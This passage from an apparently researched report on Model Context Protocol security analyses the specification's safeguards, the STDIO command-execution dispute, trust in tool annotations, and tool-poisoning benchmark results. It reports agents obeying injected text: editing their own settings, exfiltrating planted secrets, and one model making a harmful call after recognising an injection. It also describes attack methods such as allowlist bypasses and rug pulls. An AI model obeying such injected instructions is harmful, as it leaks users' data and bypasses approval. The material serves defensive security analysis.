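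VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* quotes two company executives who make the broader argument. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at Enkrypt AI, blames "insecure defaults", a mistake Baer says is common to every major protocol rollout, and wants authentication and minimal permissions built in from the first day. Carter Rees, head of AI and machine learning at Reputation, objects to relying on thousands of implementers to interpret a trust boundary the same way: "Guidance is not an architectural control." These are the judgments of experienced people, not measurements of how often developers leave safeguards out.

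Changing SHOULD to MUST would meet only a small part of the critics' complaint, because developers can omit a mandatory safeguard, just as they can an optional one, if nobody checks for it. Syed's list of recurring flaws includes both kinds of omission. Some servers answer tool calls without checking who is asking, and MCP does make authorization optional. Others pass outside content to the model without sanitizing it, even though sanitizing is a MUST. The critics would gain more from safeguards that work without any action by the developer.

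### Does MCP have any normative security requirements?

Syed goes further and writes that the specification "does not include normative security requirements". Taken literally, this is wrong. The rules on token audiences, mismatched headers and PKCE concern security and use a capitalised MUST in a specification that adopts BCP 14. The four server duties are normative too, however hard they are to check. Many of the authorization rules also predate Syed's draft, so the July revision doesn't explain the discrepancy.

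A narrower claim holds up better, that the specification offers only a general duty, or nothing, for most of the flaws Syed analyses. It includes an instruction to validate inputs, but its *Tools* page doesn't specify which addresses a server that fetches URLs should block. It requires "proper access controls", but not that a file-reading tool stay within the directories it needs. Syed's draft gives developers more guidance on how to build a safe file-reading tool than the specification does.

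Syed's draft can't fill the gap with binding rules, though. It contains several MUSTs, but it is only an informational Internet-Draft, and its stated expiry date was 3 December 2026. One of its rules also fits the older protocol better than the current one. Under that rule, servers would refuse tool calls until an opening handshake finishes, but each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities.

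### Are the Security Best Practices binding?

MCP's maintainers publish much more detailed advice in *Security Best Practices*, which is one of the project's tutorials and not part of the specification. Its stated purpose is "complementing" the authorization specification. It contains many capitalised MUSTs but, unlike the specification, doesn't adopt BCP 14 in its opening paragraphs.

Some of these MUSTs repeat rules that are already binding. For example, the authorization specification also bans servers from accepting tokens issued for other servers. Other MUSTs add detail, such as how clients must handle login addresses. A malicious MCP server can send the client a login address that is really code, which the client might then run. Clients MUST therefore accept only web addresses for login pages, and MUST NOT use the operating system's command shell to open them.

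The document also covers one-click installation, in which a user follows a link and the client sets up a local server. Before running anything, the client MUST show the exact command in full, warn that it executes code and could be dangerous, require explicit approval and let the user cancel. The client SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox, which limits what the server can access.

A developer who ignored the one-click rule could argue that a tutorial can't add requirements to a specification, and could point to the word "complementing". The maintainers could reply that they wouldn't have written MUST if they meant only to suggest it. They could easily settle the question by moving the rule into the specification or labeling it as advice. Anyone can test whether a client follows the rule by installing the client and clicking a link. This makes the rule easier to check than the specification's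 own rule about sanitizing outputs, even though the one-click rule has a weaker formal status.

### The dispute over STDIO

In 2026 a security company and MCP's creator disagreed publicly about who has to prevent a kind of attack that exploits the way a local server starts under the STDIO transport. Somebody supplies a command (a program's name and its arguments), and the SDK passes it to the operating system to run. The client tries to exchange MCP messages with the program only after it has started. If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

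This is harmless when the person who writes the command also controls the machine, because that person could have run the program anyway. Four researchers at OX Security examined applications that let someone else supply the command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that lets users add a custom STDIO server. Any operating-system command they entered ran on the machine hosting the tool. They traced the behaviour first to a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then to Anthropic's original MCP code.

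OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the resulting flaws into four families. In the first, an attacker who can reach an application's settings page for adding MCP servers types in a command. Some affected applications didn't require a login. In the second, the developers had tried to prevent this by allowing only a few named programs. The researchers bypassed the list in two products, Flowise and Upsonic, because one of the permitted programs can launch others when given the right argument.

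In the third family, injected text leads a coding assistant to edit its own MCP settings. Windsurf, a code editor, applied the change without asking the user. The other coding tools required at least one user action, although the user might not know what the edit would run. In the fourth family, the settings page offers only remote servers, but the software behind it still accepts STDIO. An attacker alters the request on its way to the application and adds a command.

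The most solid evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained more than ten entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* cites over 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. VentureBeat explains that the researchers extrapolated the 200,000 figure from the 7,000 servers. The downloads include copies of libraries in applications where no stranger can set the command, so the download count measures how far the code has spread, not how many people are at risk.

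### What did Anthropic call expected?

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, about a month after Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes a rival product, quotes Anthropic's reply from OX's full report. Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record word was "expected" and that Anthropic didn't answer its request for comment, so the fuller account of Anthropic's reasons comes from OX.

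ITPro quotes another statement to OX, in which Anthropic said the report did not describe a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning applies to the coding assistants, most of which ask before editing a settings file, but not to an exposed settings page, where the attacker fills in the form and no one is asked to approve a file edit.

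Other developers gave OX similar answers. In the replies that flyingpenguin quotes, LangChain said the application's author was responsible for checking untrusted input. The maintainers of FastMCP, a popular library for building MCP servers, replied that STDIO starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". OX also lists Amazon, NVIDIA and Google among the vendors that treated the behaviour as expected. Some vendors pointed out that they ran the code in an isolated environment. OX accepted that this keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but noted that the attacker could still use the environment's computing power for free.

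VentureBeat makes a more detailed case for Anthropic's position than Anthropic's own quoted replies do. STDIO is meant to launch programs on the machine where someone configured it, so anyone who can write the configuration already has permission to run commands there. Restricting what STDIO can launch would either break that function or move the attack into the launched program. A standard meant for everyone also can't easily restrict which programs people may run.

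### What changed afterwards?

Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. VentureBeat reports that the researchers said the change "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. As of 1 May 2026, neither the transport nor the official SDKs had changed, but the developers of LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng had released fixes, and Upsonic's developers had added a warning. Each fix protects one product, so an unrelated application built on the same SDK could still have the flaw.

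The maintainers' later documents keep to Anthropic's position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, which they have since rewritten for the stateless protocol, says that STDIO "is not inherently vulnerable". The *Security Policy* argues that a malicious server can already run code because the client started it, and that a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK defends neither against the other, and companies that run a server with reduced privileges have to enforce the isolation themselves.

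That reasoning is sound for the client and the server, but many of OX's cases involve a third party who types a command into somebody else's settings page. The client is honest, and no server is running at that moment. The policy's argument doesn't justify letting this outsider choose the program.

### Is the disagreement about duties or defaults?

OX Security and Anthropic agree on much of what application developers should do. OX Security tells developers to run MCP services in a sandbox and to treat outside configuration as untrusted, either blocking it or limiting it to trusted commands set up in advance. This advice is compatible with Anthropic's view that developers are responsible for checking their inputs.

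Anthropic and OX disagree mainly about what should happen when a developer does nothing. Anthropic considers the default secure because the machine's owner normally writes the command. For OX, the default is that the SDK runs any command it receives. OX also argues that the SDK's makers have a duty to provide a safer default, since "developers are not security engineers" and can't all be expected to find the problem independently.

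One of the four changes OX proposed was for the SDKs to block high-risk programs by default, using a list of permitted commands. OX's own findings count against this proposal, because Flowise and Upsonic already had such lists and the researchers got past both. flyingpenguin takes the Flowise case as proof that even careful developers can't secure STDIO by filtering. The case supports Anthropic's argument equally well, because the attack moved from the program name to its arguments. A list inside the SDK would need to cover both, for every program that can start another.

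Two of the other proposals would avoid that problem. Under manifest-only execution, the client would run only commands declared in a manifest, a file describing the server, and never a command built from user input. That protects an application as long as strangers can't supply the manifest. Under the "dangerous mode" proposal, the SDK would reject commands with arguments set at run time unless the developer had switched on an option with an alarming name. Developers could still switch it on carelessly, but they would have to do so explicitly, and a reviewer could search the code for it. Applications that need to launch arbitrary programs would keep working, so the objection that restrictions break STDIO is much weaker here.

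The fourth proposal is OX's call for the marketplaces where people find servers to require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it without a security review. The requirement would help users who install servers from a marketplace but wouldn't protect an exposed settings page. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub was an exception in OX's tests, which shows that checks at installation are possible.

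OX describes its remedies as protocol changes, but the first three would work mainly through the SDKs. No counterparty could enforce a new clause in the specification, because the command runs before the client and server exchange any messages. The rule that clients must show the exact command before a one-click installation helps when an honest user is about to approve something harmful, but not on an exposed settings page, where the attacker would be the one reading the warning.

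## How should a client treat tool annotations?

Before the assistant can ask anyone to approve a call to `delete_record`, the host has to identify it as a tool that deletes something. The host can't read the server's code, so it relies on the tool definition the server sent. The free-text description may explain what the tool does, but only a model or a person can interpret it. Annotations give similar information in a form that simple code can read. But they also come from the server, whose developer may be careless or dishonest, so they may be wrong.

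### What do the four hints mean?

Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, traces annotations to a change that the contributor Basil Hosmer wrote for the March 2025 revision. One field, `title`, is only a display name. The other four are true-or-false hints about behaviour. A March 2026 post on Model Context Protocol's blog gives their defaults and an example of how a client might use each one:

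| Hint | Question it answers | Value if omitted | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, or do they only add? | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | false | Retry after a failure |
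| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities, or only with a closed domain? | true | Check the results for untrusted content |

If a server's developer writes no annotations, a client that follows the defaults treats every tool as if it may destroy data, can't safely be called twice, and reaches the outside world.

The records server's developer might annotate the two tools like this (gathered here into one listing):

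```json
{
  "search_records": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  },
  "delete_record": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

`search_records` doesn't need a `destructiveHint` because the hint has no meaning for a tool that changes nothing. `delete_record` is idempotent because deleting a record that is already gone has no further effect, so the client can resend the call if the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The definition of `delete_record` at the start of the report had only `destructiveHint: true`, which is the default, so a strict client would have treated the tool the same way without it.

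`openWorldHint` is the hardest to set. The tool reads only the customer database, which is a closed domain in that sense, so `false` is a reasonable answer. But customers can type anything into the notes field, and a client that relaxes its checks because of this hint could pass a prompt injection to the model. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean outside the corporate network or just outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs, so a developer can set the hint honestly and still mislead the client.

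"Destructive" also doesn't mean "irreversible". If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, someone can restore record C-2291. A tool that sends email could have `destructiveHint` set to `false` because it only adds a message to an inbox, but nobody can make the recipient forget that message. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that no hint covers whether a tool's effect can be undone. It lists eight ways in which an agent's calls can leave the outside world in the wrong state, such as paying an invoice twice because the first acknowledgment got lost. The hints help only with duplicate actions like this, and only partly. `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a payment is safe, but it doesn't supply a key the server could use to recognise the repeat.

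### What makes a server trusted?

When MCP's contributors reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered how a client could use a flag that couldn't be trusted. Hosmer answered that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`.

As a compromise, the maintainers call every annotation a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much to trust a hint based on what it knows about the server. In the current revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page reduces this to one sentence, which requires that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers", but the page doesn't define a trusted server.

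It also doesn't explain what a client has to do when it considers something untrusted. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the Model Context Protocol's C# SDK, gives more concrete advice: clients should never make "tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, though the "should" is in lower case.

The missing definition makes a breach almost impossible to prove. A tester could publish a server whose deletion tool falsely claims `readOnlyHint: true`, install it in a host and see whether the host deletes a test record without asking. If it does, the host's developer can reply that the user trusted the server by installing it. Most clients do treat every installed server as trusted, according to the maintainers' post. The specification doesn't rule this out, so a host could arguably comply with the MUST by trusting every server it connects to.

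Ownership is a better reason than authentication to trust a server's annotations. If the company wrote the records server and runs it on its own network, a false annotation is likely to be a mistake, and the company can correct it. Authentication can establish that the client has reached `records.example.com`, but a correctly identified server can still send false annotations.

A listing in the official MCP registry doesn't help a client much in judging a tool's annotations. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records from August 2026, and reports that none of the records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. Someone who checked only the registry entry would not see the annotations and so could not judge whether they were true.

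A company could also test a server before trusting it by calling its supposedly read-only tools on dummy data and checking whether anything changed. But MCP allows a server's tool list to change, so a host that grants trust once may later act on annotations that nobody has examined.

### Which hints can a client follow without trust?

A client doesn't know whether an unfamiliar server's developer is honest, careless or malicious. It can still work out what would happen in each case if it followed a particular hint.

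| Hint, and what following it means | Honest and careful server | Careless server | Malicious server | Follow without trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true`: show a warning | A useful warning | Perhaps a needless warning | Needless warnings at worst | Yes |
| `openWorldHint: true`: check results closely | Useful checks | Perhaps needless checks | Needless checks at worst | Yes |
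| `readOnlyHint: true`: skip the prompt | One prompt fewer | Possible deletion without a prompt | Deliberate deletion without a prompt | No |
| `destructiveHint: false`: skip the warning | One warning fewer | Possible loss without a warning | Deliberate loss without a warning | No |
| `idempotentHint: true`: retry automatically | A safe retry | Perhaps a duplicate payment | A duplicate payment on purpose | No |
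| `openWorldHint: false`: relax checks on results | Less checking, but injected notes may get through | Injected text may get through | Injected text gets through on purpose | No |

If the hint is wrong in the first two rows, the user loses some time. In the other four, the user can lose a record or some money, or an attacker's text can reach the model unexamined. A client can therefore become more cautious because of any server's hint, but should become less cautious only when it has reasons from outside the protocol to believe the server. Even that may not be enough for `openWorldHint: false`, because an honest server can return text written by someone else, as the notes field shows.

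This rule is close to Hosmer's. Every default is the more cautious of the two values, so a client that strictly applies the defaults gets the same result whether it ignores an untrusted server's hints or follows only the cautious ones. The two approaches can differ for clients that don't apply the defaults, and the maintainers report that clients vary in this. If a host runs unannotated tools without asking, `destructiveHint: true` may be its only reason to stop before a deletion, and it would be unreasonable to ignore that warning because the server might be lying. A host with both an ordinary and a stern prompt could also reserve the stern one for tools explicitly marked as destructive.

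Hosmer was probably right to include `title`, however, although the maintainers' post treats it as harmless on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name. If the approval screen shows a deletion tool under the title "Find customer", the user may approve something they would have refused. Showing the tool's name instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the name comes from the server too. The host can at least show which server will receive the call and with what arguments, because it knows both.

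Ignoring read-only hints is the safer way to preserve approval prompts, but it can also make those prompts less effective. Suppose a staff member uses a third-party records server to clean up duplicates, and the model makes 20 searches and three deletions. A host that relies on the server's read-only hints would show three approval prompts, one for each deletion. A host that ignores the hints would show 23. By the fifteenth search, the staff member may be clicking "allow" without reading, and may then approve the deletions the same way.

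The company can avoid some of these prompts if it has better evidence than the hint. For example, it could give a locally run server a database password that permits only reading. `search_records` then can't delete anything from that database even if its annotation is false, so the host can skip the prompt with much less risk of an unwanted change. The maintainers recommend this kind of control, or a sandbox, wherever someone needs a guarantee. They also report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, while companies adopting MCP want more annotations.

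A server can have inaccurate annotations even if its operator is trusted. An employee might add a deletion tool by copying the definition of `search_records` and forget to change `readOnlyHint`. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises clients to down-rank or disable a tool that departs from its declared behaviour. The host would first have to detect the departure, though, and after a call it receives only whatever text the server returns. For a tool that could do serious damage, it may be worth keeping the confirmation prompt even on the company's own server.

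### Why do safe tools become risky together?

An attacker can steal data even when every annotation is true and every tool works correctly. Suppose the company connects the assistant to its records server and to an email server run by another firm. `search_records` changes nothing and `send_email` only adds messages, so the host runs both without asking for approval. If an attacker has put an injection in a customer's notes field, the model may read other customers' details and email them to the attacker.

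The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls any of the untrusted content can exploit an agent with all three. The maintainers' post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The code tool would be dangerous in almost any session, but MCP makes such combinations easy to create because users routinely connect servers from several sources.

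An annotation describes a single tool, but whether that tool is safe can depend on what else is in the session. A search tool is much less of a concern in a session that can't send anything out than in one that also has `send_email`. Even a read-only tool can leak data, because its arguments go to its server. A tool that fetches web pages may change nothing and still send a customer's name to an outsider in the URL. `readOnlyHint` only covers modification, so it's a poor reason on its own to skip a prompt that is also meant to catch leaks.

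The host can see every tool in the session, so it can apply rules that no server could. For example, after a tool returns text from an outside source, the host could mark the session as tainted and require the user's approval for any later call that might send data out. The model may still follow an instruction injected through that text, but the user gets a chance to stop the call.

Such a rule would be crude with the present hints. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` covers both tools that bring in outside text and tools that send data out. The host would have to treat every open-world tool as capable of both. Unannotated tools count as open-world by default, so in many sessions the first call would taint everything that followed.

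### What do servers declare?

Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use the four hints, using a snapshot of the official registry from 27 July 2026 that listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, so probing them would have meant running their code. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so they could record what each server declared but not whether it was true.

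Trofimov and Novikov report that 74.0% of the tools had at least one annotation hint and 61.7% had all four, but much of this comes from one publisher. That publisher, listed as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, ran 1,274 of the responding servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, every one with all four hints filled in. Without it, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) was this publisher's template. It covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

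The figures for `destructiveHint` are lower still. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also declared read-only, where the hint has no meaning. It applied to 12.9% of tools, and servers marked only 3.1% of tools as destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher hardly changes the last two shares.

Subtraction shows that servers declared about 9.8% of tools to make only additive changes. Roughly three in four of the applicable values would therefore make a client that relied on them less cautious than the default, as would every declaration that a tool is read-only. Servers mostly declare values that a client has to trust the server to act on. This isn't necessarily suspicious, because many tools are harmless and a developer gains little by writing out a default value.

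Servers that run locally are a different population. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random from 7,258 candidates and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 completed the opening exchange. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Afsar had earlier used the same instrument on a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers and found that 41.5% of tools had none. Estimates of annotation coverage based on well-known servers are therefore probably too high.

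In Afsar's sample, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. Developers seem to decide once for the whole server whether to annotate, but they often vary the values between tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of the remote servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values, though on a typical server a single combination covered about four-fifths of the tools.

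Afsar also found no fatal schema errors in any of the 2,766 tools. A client may be unable to use a tool with a broken schema, so its developer has good reason to fix it. But a tool with missing annotations still works, and the user sees extra prompts only if the host applies the defaults.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports the lowest of the three counts, with annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, about 18%. The three samples differ too much to yield one rate for the whole ecosystem, but they all show that a client will meet many unannotated tools. For those tools, the client's behaviour depends entirely on whether it applies the cautious defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) notes that even a correct annotation protects the user only if the host prompts because of it.

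The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published in 2002, is a precedent for software that acts on self-descriptions. It let a website summarise its use of cookies in a policy made of short codes, which Internet Explorer read when deciding what to block. The specification said that sites MUST make these statements in good faith. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the policies of 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. The browser didn't check for invalid, missing or contradictory codes, and 98% of the faulty policies left cookies unblocked. One faulty policy, which Microsoft's own support site had recommended as a workaround, appeared 2,756 times. Amazon's policy was the single meaningless code `AMZN`. Some errors were typos, but Leon and colleagues concluded that most came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter. Internet Explorer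 rejected third-party cookies without a policy by default, so sites had a reason to send even an inaccurate one. MCP's cautious defaults could create the same incentive, because a developer whose users complain about prompts can write `readOnlyHint: true` to remove them in any host that relies on the hint.

### Would more annotations help?

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. In their post that month, the maintainers suggested some questions for judging them. What would a client do differently because of the annotation? Is the annotation useful only if the client trusts the server? Could developers try it first in `_meta`, which already accepts custom fields? Does it help the client reason about combinations of tools?

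The last question is whether the annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If the annotation is useful only when it is true, the proposal needs a contract, which the maintainers think belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool. `readOnlyHint` would itself have trouble passing this test, because its main use is to let a client skip a prompt, which is safe only if the hint is true. The contract version would be something like the read-only database password.

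Of the pending Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), SEP-1913 on trust and sensitivity does the most to address combinations. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it in response to gaps that the two companies found when running MCP in production. A summary in the discussion of SEP-1862, a related proposal, lists markers for sensitive data, private data and signs of malicious activity. The server would attach these markers to a tool's results, to complement the annotations in the tool's definition, and the sensitivity markers would persist across agent sessions. The server could mark the one customer note in the `search_records` results that looks like an attack, whereas a hint in the tool's definition applies to every search.

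A host can rely on most of these markers only when they warn of a danger. If a server reports that a result contains private data, the host can block later emails at little risk, whoever runs the server. The host learns nothing from a missing marker, because a careless or malicious server would omit it. The proposal could make honest servers' warnings more precise, but a host still couldn't assume that an unmarked result from an unknown server is safe.

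SEP-1862 would let a client ask the server about a particular call before making it. This could help with a tool that can either read or delete data, depending on its arguments. A fixed annotation for such a tool has to describe the worst case, so the client prompts the user for every harmless lookup. But a client still couldn't rely on an unknown server's claim that a call was harmless.

SEP-1984 proposes a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, commented on an early draft that it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently when it received them. This objection is serious because many servers don't fill in even the four existing hints.

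Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up an Interest Group to consider the proposals together, with Morrow and Reichel as facilitators. It lists the three proposals above and SEP-2417, on model preferences for tools, all as drafts. The initial agenda, which the group describes as incomplete, omits three others from the March list: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The group can only recommend changes. In late November, the charter still named the original four hints as the current set and listed as open questions whether results should carry annotations and whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

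A proposal needs a working group to sponsor it before it can enter the Model Context Protocol specification, and the Interest Group can start a group if none covers the area. A proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor becomes dormant. An accepted proposal becomes final only when its specification text, reference implementation and conformance test are complete. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and the release schedule requires every proposal in it to be final and merged by mid-January. A proposal that misses that date will have to wait until at least September 2027.

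## How should a client treat tool descriptions and results?

A host can easily ignore an annotation. If an unfamiliar server marks its deletion tool as read-only, the host can still ask the user before running it. Descriptions are harder to handle because the model needs them to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. Without the description of `search_records`, the model would have to guess from the name and schema. But once the model reads a description, the text can influence anything it does next, even if the host's developer has decided not to trust that text.

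Calling the text untrusted therefore doesn't protect the model. The host can't simply strip out instructions either, because good descriptions contain them. The description of `delete_record` might tell the model to find the record number with `search_records` first. Results can contain useful instructions too. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again.

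The specification is also less explicit about descriptions than about annotations. Its *Tools* page states that clients MUST treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted, but that requirement doesn't mention descriptions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, quotes a broader principle from the specification that covers "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", but that principle uses a lower-case "should" rather than a MUST.

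### Four ways text can mislead the model

Suppose the company also connects the assistant to an outside firm's server, which offers a tool called `check_address` that verifies postal addresses. In tool poisoning, the tool's definition contains an instruction to the model alongside an ordinary description. The instruction might lead the model to look up other customers and include their details in each call, sending the firm data it doesn't need. It could be in the main description, a parameter's description or an annotation. Because the model reads the definition before choosing a tool, the attack can work even if the model never calls `check_address`.

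A server can also change after it passes a review, which security researchers call a rug pull. The company's administrator might approve `check_address` in March and never see an instruction that the firm adds in June. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, includes cases where the definition stays the same but the operator replaces the code behind it. According to the catalogue, current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

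Text from one server can steer the use of another server's tool. The definition of `check_address` might contain a false rule about when to use `delete_record`. If the model followed it, the records server would receive a well-formed call with a valid token and nothing to show that another firm's text had prompted it. More simply, if the outside server also offers a tool called `search_records`, the host may send it a query meant for the company's own server. Under MCP, tool names SHOULD be unique within a server, but two servers can use the same name.

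Finally, a result can carry instructions from someone who doesn't run a server, such as a customer who types them into the notes field. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database service. Researchers showed that an injection in a support ticket could cause a coding assistant to expose private tables through a connected MCP server. The assistant had direct access to the database, far more than it needed to read tickets. Reviewing the server's tool definitions wouldn't have revealed the injection, because it arrived as data.

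### Descriptions that are wrong without an attack

A description can also mislead the model because somebody wrote it carelessly or forgot to update it. To find out how common this is, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers listed on several marketplaces. About 11% had no description. The paper compared the descriptions of the other 17,030 with their code.

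Their detector collects a tool's main function and the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description matches the code and, in a separate query, whether it conflicts with the code. If the answers contradict each other, a third query asks the model to weigh the two explanations. On 400 pairs of descriptions and code that people had checked, the first question alone found fewer than half of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but more than a fifth of the pairs it flagged were false alarms.

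The full method flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of those extracted, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. To validate these results, two researchers independently checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs of descriptions and code, and a third settled their disagreements. Eight of the flagged descriptions matched their code, and five of the unflagged ones didn't.

That gives a recall of 97.5%, but only for a sample split evenly between flagged and unflagged tools. In the full set, unflagged tools are about eight times as common as flagged ones. If the same error rates hold there, the detector missed roughly 380 mismatches, and the true mismatch rate is closer to 13% of the tools with descriptions.

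The most common fault, found in 35% of the flagged cases, was a description that claimed something the code didn't do. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve an order on a trading exchange, but the code submitted the order without asking. If a host relied on such a description and skipped its own prompt, the user would never be asked for approval. In about a quarter of cases, the code had effects that the description left out. For example, a PDF converter described as local uploaded the file to an outside service.

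The researchers didn't try to establish why each mismatch arose, so some could be deliberate. They suggest stale documentation, imprecise wording and features added later as ordinary causes. Any of these can produce a mismatch without an instruction aimed at the model. Scanners built to find attacks mostly miss these mismatches. The better of two MCP security scanners flagged 50 of the 197 in the hand-checked sample.

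### How often does tool poisoning work?

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the most recent large test, reported in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They gave 18 models a legitimate server with tools for reading files and sending web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions, and a folder containing a planted secret. They then gave each model a harmless request and watched for attempts to read the secret or send data to an address they controlled. They ran 45 attack scenarios with each model on each of 12 software setups between 22 and 24 July 2026.

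The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. That average depends on which models the researchers happened to include, and a company will usually care about the one it uses:

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
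| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Newer models weren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as its predecessor, although the newer Claude models did much better than the older ones. Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from following it, either. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then still made the harmful call.

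The runs counted as successes varied in severity. The planted secret reached the researchers' address in 255 runs, about 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the address received a request without the secret. In the remaining successes, the only evidence was that the software had carried out a harmful call. The 2.8% probably understates the danger, because over a thousand of those harmful calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which were stubs that recorded the call without sending anything on. A real attacker who controlled that server would already have any data the model had put in the call.

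The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they come from tests of published techniques that the models may have encountered in training. An attacker can invent a new technique, or find the few that work on a particular model and use only those. The rates also apply only once somebody has installed the malicious server. The tests covered several kinds of attack, but the breakdown doesn't give a separate rate for instructions in tool results.

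MCPTox, an earlier benchmark from 2025, reported attack success rates of up to 72.8%, but it counted harmful calls that a model produced, whether or not software carried them out.

### Does the surrounding software help?

Eleven of the 12 setups used an agent framework, a library for building agents. The other used OpenAI's programming interface directly, and attacks on it succeeded in 25.3% of runs. Eight of the frameworks had attack success rates within about two percentage points of that. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code and found that none of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

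Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios copied the name of a legitimate tool. This stopped 250 runs before anything reached the model. Without those runs, its rate would be 25%, close to the others, though over fewer scenarios. For five other frameworks, the study's test code kept the malicious tool when names clashed, which may have raised their rates.

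The researchers sent five disclosures of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. Microsoft said that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of an MCP SDK replied that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, since the attacker would control any notification of a change.

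The SDK maintainers are right about notifications. Under MCP, servers that support them SHOULD notify subscribed clients when the tool list changes, but a malicious server can choose not to. LangChain also has a point, since a library can't tell which sentences in a description its users would object to. But neither argument is a reason for the library not to store a definition and report that it has changed. Doing so requires no judgment about the text, and the library already handles every definition.

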